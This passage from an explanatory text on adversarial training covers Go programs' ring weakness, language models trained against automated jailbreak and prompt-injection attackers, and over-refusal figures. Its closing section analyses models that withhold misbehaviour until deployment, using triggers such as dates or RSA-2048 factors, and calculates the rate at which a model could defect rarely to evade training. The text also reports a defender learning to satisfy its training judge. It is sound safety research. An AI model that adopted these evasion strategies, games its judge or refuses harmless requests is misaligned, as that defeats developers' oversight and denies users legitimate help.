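Some defenders seemed much harder to beat than others during the nine rounds. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they had trained against once those defenders had 16 or more visits. Anyone who stopped after round 8 might have concluded that the defence was working.

But the final adversary could beat every defender in the series, including those three, even at 4,096 visits, so the three defenders' own adversaries had missed effective attacks. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries may have got stuck in local optima, refining the first attack that had some success instead of looking for a better one. If so, the adversary was the side that was stuck, as it was when policy A faced attack 1.

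There are other possible explanations. The adversaries in rounds 6 and 8 trained for only about 300 GPU-days each, compared with 1,005 for the final one. The researchers also improved the training settings during round 9. And the three defenders might have been harder to exploit, so that a successful attack took longer to find. Tseng and colleagues consider this about as plausible as stuck adversaries. Training several new adversaries from different starting points for equal time could help settle the question, but it would have taken a lot of compute.

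Other results suggest that what an adversary finds depends heavily on where it starts and how its training unfolds:

- An adversary that started as a copy of the undefended KataGo made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps. Other runs had clearly improved by that point.
- The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found an attack that also worked against deep search.
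- The ring adversary trained against the December 2023 network won 27% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The one trained against the May 2024 network won 35% against the same December network, after about a quarter as much additional training.

In the last case, the researchers guess that the first adversary happened to find a narrow attack that small changes could not easily improve. Its 27% was a correct but loose lower bound on the December network's weakness. A flat training curve is also weak evidence of safety, because a run that seems to have levelled off might still improve suddenly, as the original adversary did.

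Wu expects adversaries to behave like this. Rings vary in size, in the number of empty points they enclose, in the state of the group inside, and in many other ways, which combine into an enormous number of different fights. Once an adversary finds one version that wins, training does little to push it toward others, so the defender sees only one or two versions in each round. All the adversaries in the nine rounds used rings. A person who could stop one could almost certainly stop them all, but the defender's learning carried over less smoothly.

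### Does self-play cause the weakness?

The transformer's defeats led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that self-play leaves programs in a local equilibrium, here one where the programs judge groups by a method that fails on rings. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Such an equilibrium could persist because both sides in self-play use the same network. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, the ring's owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't try to capture it, so game results rarely correct the error. A small step towards the attack would also look like a mistake, because the strategy consists mostly of poor moves that work only if the opponent blunders at the end.

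The explanation fits the fact that separately developed programs share the weakness, and that an outside adversary could find what self-play had missed. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned entirely from human games, without self-play, and still lost 70% of its games from ring positions, so self-play is not necessary for the weakness. A simpler explanation for both cases is that a network may be unable to judge rings if its training data contains few of them. Human games would contain few vulnerable rings because people presumably see the danger and avoid building them.

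Self-play could still explain why far more training did not solve the problem in KataGo, because a program that generates its own games can keep producing data with the same gap however long it trains. One way to test this would be to train two Go programs with the same network and compute, one by ordinary self-play and one against a varied population, and then attack both with new adversaries. *Beyond the Board* also leaves open the possibility that something in the strategy of Go itself is responsible, in which case both programs would fail.

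### How much protection the defences gave

None of the three defences made a program robust by the standards Tseng and colleagues had set. The defended programs still made game-losing blunders that an amateur would avoid, and most of the successful adversaries used a small fraction of the defender's compute. Extra search helped against some attacks, including the superko trick, but the programs needed more of it to overcome the strongest ring adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves.

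The defences did make some attacks harder. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of games at 10 million visits per move. The defender from the nine rounds used less than a hundredth of that search and lost 42% of games to its strongest known adversary. Blocking a known attack also took relatively little compute. Across the nine rounds, defence used 282 GPU-days and attack used 5,114, about 18 times as much.

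These figures can support opposite conclusions about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. An attacker needs only a fraction of the compute used to train the defender, but most of the defender's compute went into learning to play Go. If we count only the compute used during the nine rounds, each new attack took much more than the defence against it. However, a developer who wants to stop attacks before anyone uses them has to find them first, and so needs compute for both. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage.

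They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Finding enough attacks would require more efficient methods, such as latent adversarial training, which alters a network's internal signals instead of its inputs. They also suggest population methods such as PSRO, which might discover ring attacks during ordinary training.

Whether this would work depends largely on whether practice against some rings eventually protects against the rest. KataGo's official training has shown little sign of that so far. The ring adversary trained against the May 2023 network needed about 1,155 GPU-days of additional training and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The figures were about 1,098 GPU-days and 65% for the December 2023 network, and about 293 GPU-days and 75% for the May 2024 network. The adversaries' training methods improved over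 that period and the later networks had a different design, so the trend doesn't show that KataGo became easier to exploit. But if its defences had been generalising well, each new attack should have been harder to find than the last.

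## Language models trained against automated attackers

When developers train a language model to resist misuse by using an automated attacker, the learner is the defender, and the adversary is a model that writes inputs meant to make the defender fail. Some failures are jailbreaks, in which the defender helps with a harmful request it should have refused. Others are prompt injections, in which the defender obeys instructions planted in something it reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Unlike a win in Go, the safety of an answer cannot be settled by rules, so developers need a judge, usually another language model, to score each exchange.

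### The training loop

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version of the loop, which they call Self-RedTeam, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

1. The attacker receives a seed request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it without changing its intent.
2. The defender answers the rewritten request.
3. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
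4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring outputs of each side more likely.

The seeds include harmless requests because a defender that faced only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The defender loses points for refusing a harmless request, and the attacker gains points for provoking that refusal. The attacker loses points if its rewrite changes the seed's intent.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which concentrates on prompt injection. The attacker may change only one piece of outside material in a task, such as a search result, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these limits, and the attacker earns nothing for them. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing its task, so it gains nothing by abandoning every task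 that looks suspicious.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the obvious reward for the attacker, the negative of the defender's reward, makes the attacker's job too easy. The attacker could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Similarly, the hostile maze setter could win without teaching the learner anything. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker instead earns its reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

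### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for training both sides. Suppose the judge scores every exchange between −1 and 1, with negative scores for unsafe answers and 0 for a plain refusal. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The defender can average 0 by refusing everything, so at a Nash equilibrium it must average at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below 0, which contradicts the equilibrium. So at an equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt the attacker could send, at least according to the judge's scores.

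Unlike a player of rock-paper-scissors, the defender also sees the attack before it answers, so its best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on what else the attacker might have sent. Paulus and colleagues use this to show that their game has exactly one equilibrium, given a penalty that keeps both models close to their starting points. A defender that stored a separate answer for every prompt wouldn't need to cycle between strategies, as the prey robots did because they could follow only one at a time. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to resist one attack can make it forget how to resist another.

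The guarantee also does not ensure that training will reach the equilibrium. The attacker can get stuck in a local optimum, as the Go adversaries may have done. The penalty that keeps the attacker close to its starting point also keeps its attacks in readable language, so even a perfect result would leave unreadable strings of characters untested.

### Fixed and co-trained attackers

Paulus and colleagues tested several parts of AdvGame by removing them one at a time. The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows the share of harmful prompts from three standard jailbreak collections that drew a harmful answer.

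| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| With a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| With a judge that scores answers singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Without averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The fixed attacker learned the required output format but did not learn to attack better. Training the attacker halved the failure rate on WildJailbreak and made almost no difference on HarmBench. The version with a fixed attacker still achieved most of the improvement over the original model, including 53 of the 61 points on WildJailbreak.

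Two other design choices in AdvGame mattered more. First, its judge compares two answers and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues think is harder to exploit than a numerical score for a single answer. Second, the method generates its training text using a moving average of each model's recent weights, which makes training more stable. Averaging weights is less risky here than with unrelated networks, because successive versions from one run are usually similar.

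Self-RedTeam shows a larger benefit from co-training. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 either on a fixed set of attacks or by self-play. The original model failed on 74.2% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Training on fixed attacks lowered this to 51.4%, and self-play lowered it to 27.2%. The model trained on fixed attacks soon handled its training prompts almost perfectly, so it had little more to learn from them. Self-play took 44–48% longer and used about 50% more training samples, which may explain some of the difference.

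The two comparisons are less contradictory than they appear, because a fixed set of attacks never changes, while AdvGame's fixed attacker kept writing new prompts even though it wasn't improving. Much of the benefit of co-training may therefore come from a steady supply of new attacks, and less from attacks that respond to the defender. This is only a plausible reading, since the studies used different models, rewards and judges. A direct test would compare a static list, a fixed attacker and a co-trained attacker in the same setup.

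Wallace and colleagues come closest to such a test. They trained a smaller model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series against three attackers. The first was a frozen model instructed to attack, the second was a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and the third was trained alongside the defender through self-play. Training against the third attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out prompt injections. The second attacker could already adapt each attack to the defender, so the result suggests that an attacker that learns from past attempts trains a more robust defender than one that starts its search afresh each time.

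### Attackers that narrow

An attacker trained against one fixed defender gains nothing by using any attack except the one that works best. Liu and colleagues tested this by training only the attacker. Another language model sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics, and one tactic made up 86.3% of them. When the defender also trained, through self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, presumably because the defender learned to resist whichever tactic was most common. Hillis's parasites similarly put common network designs at a disadvantage.

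Even with self-play, attackers can still rely on a few kinds of attack. By a measure that gives little weight to rare tactics, Liu and colleagues' self-play attacker effectively used 4.6 of the 35 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the attacker that trained alone. In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary experiments, attackers that trained alongside a single defender often narrowed to one class of attack.

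Adding more defenders helped. When defenders have different weaknesses, no single attack beats them all, so the attacker has to find out what each one is vulnerable to. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which suggests the attacker had tailored them. Using a population of learners keeps the opponent from specialising, whereas AlphaStar's league used a population of opponents to find the learner's weaknesses.

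Narrowing can eventually make an attacker worse than it was before training. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared their method with MAGIC, an earlier one that also trains an attacker and a defender in alternation. They tested each attacker on 600 harmful requests, against its own defender and against four models that neither attacker had trained against.

| Attacker | Success against own defender | Average success against unfamiliar models |
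|---|---|---|
| No attack training | – | 33.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 7.7% | 43.9% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 3.8% | 14.3% |
| DACE, step 150 | 4.5% | 63.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 5.3% | 67.7% |

Both attackers nearly always lost to their own defenders, so the decline of MAGIC's attacker and the improvement of DACE's were not visible in the scores within each pair. This is another example of the Red Queen effect. Disengagement may explain why MAGIC's attacker declined, since by the end it won fewer than 5% of its contests. DACE's attacker won about as rarely, but it had another source of reward.

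Matches between attackers and defenders from different points in training can also detect this kind of failure. Wallace and colleagues ran such matches and found that later attackers did better against almost every defender, old or new. Yu and colleagues found steady progress on both sides of DACE. Neither result shows cycling, although every opponent in these matches came from the same run.

### Measuring collapse and forgetting

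Yu and colleagues give precise definitions of the two problems. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, which makes 120 strategies. Write $p_b$ for the share of the attacker's prompts that use strategy $b$. The entropy of these shares,

$$H(\mathbf{p}) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

is zero when the attacker uses one strategy and reaches its maximum, $\log 120$, when it uses all 120 equally. The attacker has collapsed at step $t$ if

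$$\frac{H(\mathbf{p}_t)}{\log 120} < \tau$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. For example, an attacker that divides its prompts evenly among 12 strategies has a ratio of 0.52.

For forgetting, they take the attacks $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ that succeeded at some earlier step $t_0$ and replay them against the defender at a later step $t$. If $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ is the probability that attack $x$ succeeds at step $t$, the forgetting statistic is

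$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

The defender has forgotten if $F$ exceeds a small positive tolerance.

This definition misses many relapses. Suppose a set of attacks succeeds 60% of the time at first, training reduces that to 5%, and the rate then climbs back to 30%. The defender has lost some of what it learned, but $F$ is $0.30 - 0.60 = -0.30$, which counts as no forgetting. Comparing the current rate with the lowest rate since $t_0$ would catch the relapse.

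The entropy ratio can also be similar for attackers with very different coverage. Over the last 15 steps of training, MAGIC's attacker used 46% of the 120 strategies and DACE's used 88%, yet their ratios were 0.71 and 0.72. DACE's attacker used most of its strategies only rarely. The two attackers were almost equally diverse by the formal definition, but the difference in coverage is more informative.

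### Rewarding coverage and replaying old attacks

DACE pays its attacker extra for using neglected strategies. It keeps an archive of successful attacks and calculates a gain $g(b)$, the amount by which one more attack with strategy $b$ would raise the archive's entropy. This gain shrinks as the archive grows, so DACE divides it by $g_{\text{best}}$, the largest gain that any strategy could currently achieve. An attack with strategy $b$ then earns

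$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{g(b)}{g_{\text{best}} + \varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose there are three strategies, and the archive holds 6 attacks that use the first, 3 that use the second and 1 that uses the third. Another attack using the first strategy would lower the entropy, so its reward is 0. An attack using the second gets 0.19, and one using the third gets the full 1. If the archive held 60, 30 and 10 attacks instead, adding one that uses the third strategy would raise the entropy by about a seventh as much, but the rewards would be similar, at 0, 0.22 and 1.

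An attack that fails still earns half of this bonus, which may be why DACE's attacker kept improving while it lost almost every contest with its own defender. The bonus also rewards real changes of strategy, whereas a bonus based on wording might reward an attacker for rephrasing the same idea. The attacker labels its own strategy, so it could in principle claim a rare one and write something else. Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier check 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training, and it agreed with the attacker's label at least 94% of the time.

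To prevent forgetting, DACE trains the defender on 32 old attacks along with every 64 new ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, had already used a form of replay in a method called Safety Self-Play. Their method gives each stored attack $i$ the priority

$$(1 - \bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the defender's latest score on the attack, $n_i$ is the number of times it has been replayed, $N$ is the number of stored attacks and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours attacks that the defender still handles badly, and the second favours those it has rarely practised. Once the latest score is high enough, the method deletes the attack. Yu and colleagues object that a model's answers vary, so one lucky refusal can make a dangerous attack look solved.

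DACE instead counts how often each attack has recently succeeded ($s_i$) and failed ($f_i$), and estimates its success rate as

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1 + s_i}{2 + s_i + f_i}$$

A new attack enters the archive with one success, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. One safe result lowers the estimate to 1/2, and a second lowers it to 2/5, which is below the deletion threshold of 0.45. Each replay tries four answers and counts as safe only if all four are safe. The counts of successes and safe results shrink by 10% every round, so older results matter less as the defender changes. DACE chooses attacks for replay by drawing a random success rate for each one from the range that its counts make plausible, then taking the 32 attacks with the highest draws. This technique, called Thompson sampling, mostly picks attacks that are known to work but sometimes picks ones with little evidence either way.

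Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The table shows failures on WildJailbreak, how much of the strategy grid the archive covered at the end, and how often attacks from around step 100 succeeded against the final defender.

| Version | WildJailbreak failures | Strategies covered | Success of old attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% |
| No coverage reward | 15.0% | 34.7% | 9.4% |
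| No replay | 16.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% |
| No preparatory training for the attacker | 30.1% | 95.0% | 9.7% |

When the coverage reward was removed, the attacker narrowed to a few kinds of attack, though the defender still resisted old attacks fairly well. The attacker stayed diverse without replay, but old attacks worked again. The coverage reward and replay therefore seem to address separate problems, and either problem alone more than doubled the failure rate.

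The last column gives only the final success rate, so it isn't the statistic $F$. A high figure could mean that the defender forgot an attack or that it never fully learned to resist it. The pattern over time suggests forgetting. Without replay, attacks from around step 100 succeeded 24.5% of the time, those from step 200 20.1%, and those from step 300 12.8%. If the defender had failed to learn, the oldest attacks would probably not have been the most successful, since attackers tend to improve. With replay, the three rates were all between 7% and 8.2%. But the full version may have practised on some of the same attacks it was tested on, so its low rates show that replay preserves old skills but are weaker evidence about whether those skills generalise.

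The last row shows the results without preparatory training, which teaches the attacker to name a strategy and write a matching attack before reinforcement learning begins. The attacker still covered 95% of the grid and the defender still resisted old attacks, but the defender failed on WildJailbreak more than four times as often as with the full method. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker. Training can therefore score well on both measures and still leave the defender poorly prepared if the attacks are varied but weak. Each version had only one training run.

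### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play use a single model as both attacker and defender, while AdvGame and DACE use separate models. Sharing weights saves memory, and Wang and colleagues argue that a model in both roles can directly discover its own weaknesses. But the two roles train the same weights toward opposing goals. Liu and colleagues had to rescale the learning signal separately for each role before a single model could learn both.

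Paulus and colleagues think a shared model might learn to refuse in its attacking role, which would leave the defender with nothing to practise on. They also argue that a model is unsafe as a defender if it can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions. Liu and colleagues' results show that such a model can still become much better at refusing harmful requests. However, anyone who could recreate the instructions for the attacking role might still be able to use the model's attacking skill. Using separate weights for the attacker and defender avoids this risk.

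The Go results suggest another possible drawback of having one network play both sides, since a mistake in its judgement can affect both the attack and the defence. An outside judge lets a language model learn from an unsafe answer that it failed to recognise in either role, but only if the attacker happens to write a prompt that produces it. Separate models that start from the same weights may also share blind spots at first, so separating them is only a partial remedy.

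One version of AdvGame uses much the same kind of reinforcement learning as Self-RedTeam but gives the attacker and defender separate weights. It failed on 22.3% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam in the same tests. That version also rewards the attacker differently, so the separate weights may not be responsible for the improvement. Finding out would require comparing shared and separate weights while keeping the rewards, judge and amount of training the same.

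### How well the defenders hold up

OpenAI has applied this kind of training on the largest scale. Its attacker model, GPT-Red, started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and was trained against a range of the company's earlier models, using about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks along with its ordinary tasks. Training GPT-5.6 this way seems closer to training on a large archive of strong attacks than to self-play, because GPT-Red had mostly adapted to earlier defenders.

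Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out from training one set of tasks from each area, and all coding tasks in which the model works with files and tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. In another exercise, which used scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks. It succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. The model also resisted all the attacks people wrote for that competition, once the researchers corrected one grading error.

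These are large improvements, and the tests kept more out of training than most do. For one difficult class of prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. But all the figures are OpenAI's own, and in most of the tests the attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on, though the tasks and individual attacks were new. The people in the competition were new attackers, but they had written their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt to it.

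In Go, defenders that could beat every earlier adversary still lost to new adversaries trained against them. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to freeze it and train several attackers against it, ideally from different starting points and with as much computing power as GPT-Red received. GPT-Red adapted its attacks during the competition exercise, but its weights stayed the same. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved and plan to train stronger attackers against their more robust models. Even those attackers could miss failures that occur without an attack.

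An attacker with a low success rate per attempt can also have a good chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, that chance would be 56% over 20 attempts. Real attempts on the same task are probably not independent, since a defence that stops one may stop similar ones, so the true figure could be much lower. Wallace and colleagues also point out that their exercise left out the other safeguards of a deployed product, and those safeguards should make attacks less likely to succeed.

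Tests of the smaller defenders used attackers from outside the training run, and the results depended on how closely the attacks resembled those in training. Two automated methods that write readable prompts succeeded 45.0% and 48.8% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, but 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against the AdvGame defender. A method that uses the model's gradients to construct unreadable strings still succeeded against the AdvGame defender 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. As with image classifiers, protection against one kind of attack only partly carried over to another.

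Defenders trained on single prompts had even more trouble with conversations. Yu and colleagues tested DACE against an automated attacker that spreads a harmful request over several exchanges and tries ten plans for each request. At least one plan succeeded for 94.9% of requests against the original model and for 79.1% against the DACE defender. Covering more of the grid had helped, but the grid included only single prompts.

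Measured robustness also depends heavily on the judge. Yu and colleagues used the model Qwen3Guard to supply rewards during training and to score the main results. They then had two other judges score the same defenders' answers on WildJailbreak.

| Judge | Original model | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

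The DACE defender failed almost four times as often under either new judge as under Qwen3Guard. It had apparently learned in part to satisfy Qwen3Guard, much as a classifier can learn to defeat a one-step attack without becoming robust. DACE still did better than MAGIC on most of the other benchmarks, but GPT-4o's scores for the two were almost the same on this one. The tests that removed parts of DACE used Qwen3Guard's scores, so the benefits of the coverage reward and replay could also be smaller than they seem. Training with a different judge gave a similar result, with 7.4% failures according to Qwen3Guard, so the method doesn't depend on using the same judge for training and evaluation.

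### Refusing too much and losing other skills

A defender can reduce its failure rate by refusing anything that looks suspicious. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests written to resemble attacks, and the first two columns of the table below show how often each model answered them. The other two show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a stronger model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary helpfulness.

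| Method and model | Harmless requests answered, before | After | Helpfulness, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | 100% | 94.4% | 29.9% | 27.6% |
| AdvGame, Llama 8B | 98.8% | 69.9% | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 14B | 99.2% | 96.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama 8B | 98.4% | 93.6% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| DACE, Qwen 7B | 99.2% | 99.4% | 33.7% | 36.0% |
| DACE, Llama 8B | 99.2% | 96.0% | 24.2% | 23.1% |

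The studies used different judges, so the figures are only comparable within a row. The Qwen models mostly lost little, while all three methods made Llama refuse more often. The worst case is AdvGame's Llama defender, which refused about three in ten harmless requests, so its low failure rate on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts (6.4%) is less impressive. On another test, XSTest, it became slightly more willing to answer harmless questions, so the extra refusals seem concentrated on requests that look like jailbreaks.

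Self-RedTeam preserved helpfulness only because Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training. Self-play alone reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the conversations raised it to 38.1%, but failures on WildJailbreak rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. Llama also answered 93.6% of the harmless requests when it could reason privately before each answer, but only 52.8% when it could not.

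That 93.6% may not be easy to reproduce. When Paulus and colleagues trained a Llama defender with Self-RedTeam's public code and scored it with GPT-4o, it answered 72.8% of the harmless requests, close to their own method's 69.9%.

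## Failures that the adversary never triggers

The tests of Go programs and language models all used attacks that somebody could construct. Some failures may occur only on inputs that no adversary produces during training, because those inputs are rare or nobody can make them yet. A learner could therefore beat every adversary it meets in training and still fail afterward.

### The argument and its premises

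The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Training penalises a failure only if it occurs on an input that the adversary produces.
2. Two policies that respond identically to all those inputs get the same training signal, even if one of them fails badly elsewhere.
3. Success against the adversary therefore cannot by itself show that rare or deliberately withheld failures are gone.

Suppose policy C behaves exactly like policy B against attacks 1 and 2, but scores 0 against a third attack that the adversary never uses. B and C both score 0.7 throughout training, so their scores give no reason to prefer B.

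The first premise holds for methods that judge only what the learner does. Most learners also train on ordinary data, which can expose some failures, but that data is limited. The premise may even overstate how many failures are penalized, because a failure also escapes the penalty when the judge misses it, as Qwen3Guard apparently did with many of the DACE defender's answers. The premise does not hold for methods that inspect or alter the learner's internal workings, which is why some proposed remedies do this.

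The second premise is true of scores by definition. But two networks with the same outputs can have different weights, so a training step that corrects some other mistake may affect them differently. It could remove the hidden failure from one of them by accident.

Even if both premises hold, they don't establish how likely policy C is. The same argument applies to every learner, because every learner meets inputs it never trained on. A classifier that learned to recognise cats from a finite set of photographs still recognises new cats. Training favours some of the policies that fit its data over others, and correcting the failures an adversary finds may also correct other failures with the same cause. GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks held out of its training is evidence that corrections carry over, but the Go defenders' trouble with new kinds of ring suggests that they do so unevenly.

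Generalisation to new tests is weaker evidence against failures that a model withholds during training. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it detects a sign that training is over. It will behave well on any new test that lacks the sign, just as a model without the failure would. If the adversary happens to produce a rough imitation of the sign and the model misbehaves, the penalty can teach the model either to stop misbehaving or to distinguish the imitation from the real sign. Both changes remove the failure that the adversary found.

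### One input in a million

A random tester can miss a rare failure even if nothing is hiding it. If a failure occurs on a share $p$ of inputs, then $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent trials falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. A tester therefore needs about 3 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on one input in a million. A system with that failure rate would fail about 100 times in 100 million similar requests.

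Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) asks how much a clean record should reassure us. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on all $n$ training steps, and we considered every possible failure rate equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in $m$ steps of deployment is then

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After 3 million clean steps, the chance of a failure in the next 3 million is about 50%. To keep it to 1%, the developer would have to stop after about 30,000 more steps. These figures assume at the start that a 50% failure rate is as plausible as one near zero, which is pessimistic for a well-trained system. The risk of serious harm is also much lower if it takes several failures to cause it. If it takes three, a 1% chance of one failure becomes roughly a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

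A model could also withhold failures without a trigger, by misbehaving rarely and at random. Suppose it aims to misbehave at least once in $m$ steps of deployment, but is removed if it misbehaves during the $n$ steps of training. If it behaves well with probability $q$ at each step, it succeeds with probability $q^n(1-q^m)$, which is highest when $q^m = n/(n+m)$. With 3 million steps in each phase, the model would misbehave about once in 4.3 million steps. If it got through training, it would have a 50% chance of misbehaving in deployment, almost the same as for an accidental fault.

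These calculations assume that deployment looks just like training. A model that can tell the two apart does not need to take any risk during training.

### What a searching adversary can reach

Search makes some rare failures easy to find. Suppose a model fails only when 20 bits of its input match a particular pattern, which happens in about one random input in a million. If the model's output shifts slightly whenever one more bit matches, an adversary that flips one bit at a time needs at most 21 tests to find the pattern. If the output changes only when all 20 bits match, the tests give no sign of getting closer, and the adversary needs about half a million of them on average. With a 200-bit pattern, the adversary needs at most 201 tests in the first case and more than $10^{59}$ on average in the second.

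A searching adversary's chance of finding a failure therefore depends much more on whether the failure leaves traces on nearby inputs than on how often it occurs. Gradient masking in image classifiers removes these traces without removing the failures.

An adversary cannot produce some triggers even if it knows exactly what they are. Paul Christiano gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has published. The model could check proposed factors with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to produce the trigger. If someone eventually publishes the factors, the deployed model could encounter them and misbehave.

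Simpler triggers can work too. Hubinger suggests the date, since a model trained on web text might learn to recognise a year after its training data ends. An adversary could write a false date into a prompt, but the model may have other evidence about when it is running. Hubinger also considers a trigger such as a proof of an unproven conjecture, where the adversary can't establish that such an input exists.

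### A text filter trained for high reliability

The best-documented attempt to eliminate rare failures used a deliberately simple task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had one language model add a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt. They trained a second model as a filter to block any continuation in which a character was injured, and counted any such continuation that the filter missed as a catastrophic failure.

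The first filter trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, most of which described no injuries. The researchers then added examples from three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the filter rated as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter still rated as safe. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the filter's score. The researchers kept the total number of training snippets the same, so later filters had no advantage from extra data.

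The finished filters blocked any continuation they rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious, which meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless snippets. The story generator could try again after a rejection, and people liked the filtered continuations almost as much as unfiltered ones. The researchers tested each filter on about 100,000 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious.

| Filter | Attack examples added | Injurious snippets missed |
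|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 2 |
| After manual attacks | 1,492 | 3 |
| After paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 |
| After tool-assisted attacks | 4,904 | 2 |

Adversarial training made no visible difference here, but the test could hardly have detected one. Two misses in 2,447 snippets is a rate of about 0.08%, and a filter with that miss rate would have no misses in about 14% of tests this size. The researchers would have needed far more labelled snippets to show even a halving of the rate.

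They therefore also measured how long it took people to find a failure. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average against the first filter and 26 against the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44. Adversarial training had roughly doubled the time an attack took, which is progress by the graded standard Timbers and colleagues suggested for game-playing agents. But a contractor could still usually defeat the final filter in under an hour.

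The successful attacks on the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier filters, so most of the remaining failures had existed from the start and three rounds of attack had missed them. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a passage that only implied a character's father had died. When the researchers used the tool with different tactics, they found passages describing direct injuries that the filter accepted. Part of the gain may therefore have been resistance to the contractors' usual tactics.

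These failures were probably gaps in understanding, because the filter was a small model with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expect a larger model to do much better. That would reduce accidental failures, but a larger model might also be better at recognising when to produce a failure it had withheld.

### Describing inputs that nobody can construct

Christiano's plan for worst-case training, which he set out in 2018 and 2019, starts by asking less of the model. The adversary looks only for unacceptable behaviour, and "acceptable" behaviour includes honest mistakes and doing nothing useful. The plan relies on two assumptions about it:

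- A model that always behaves acceptably, and performs well on average, is good enough.
- Requiring acceptable behaviour on every input doesn't make a hard problem much harder.

The second assumption is plausible for behaviour such as deceiving the developer, which a model can avoid by not attempting it. It is less plausible for the text filter, where even a well-meaning model could overlook an injury.

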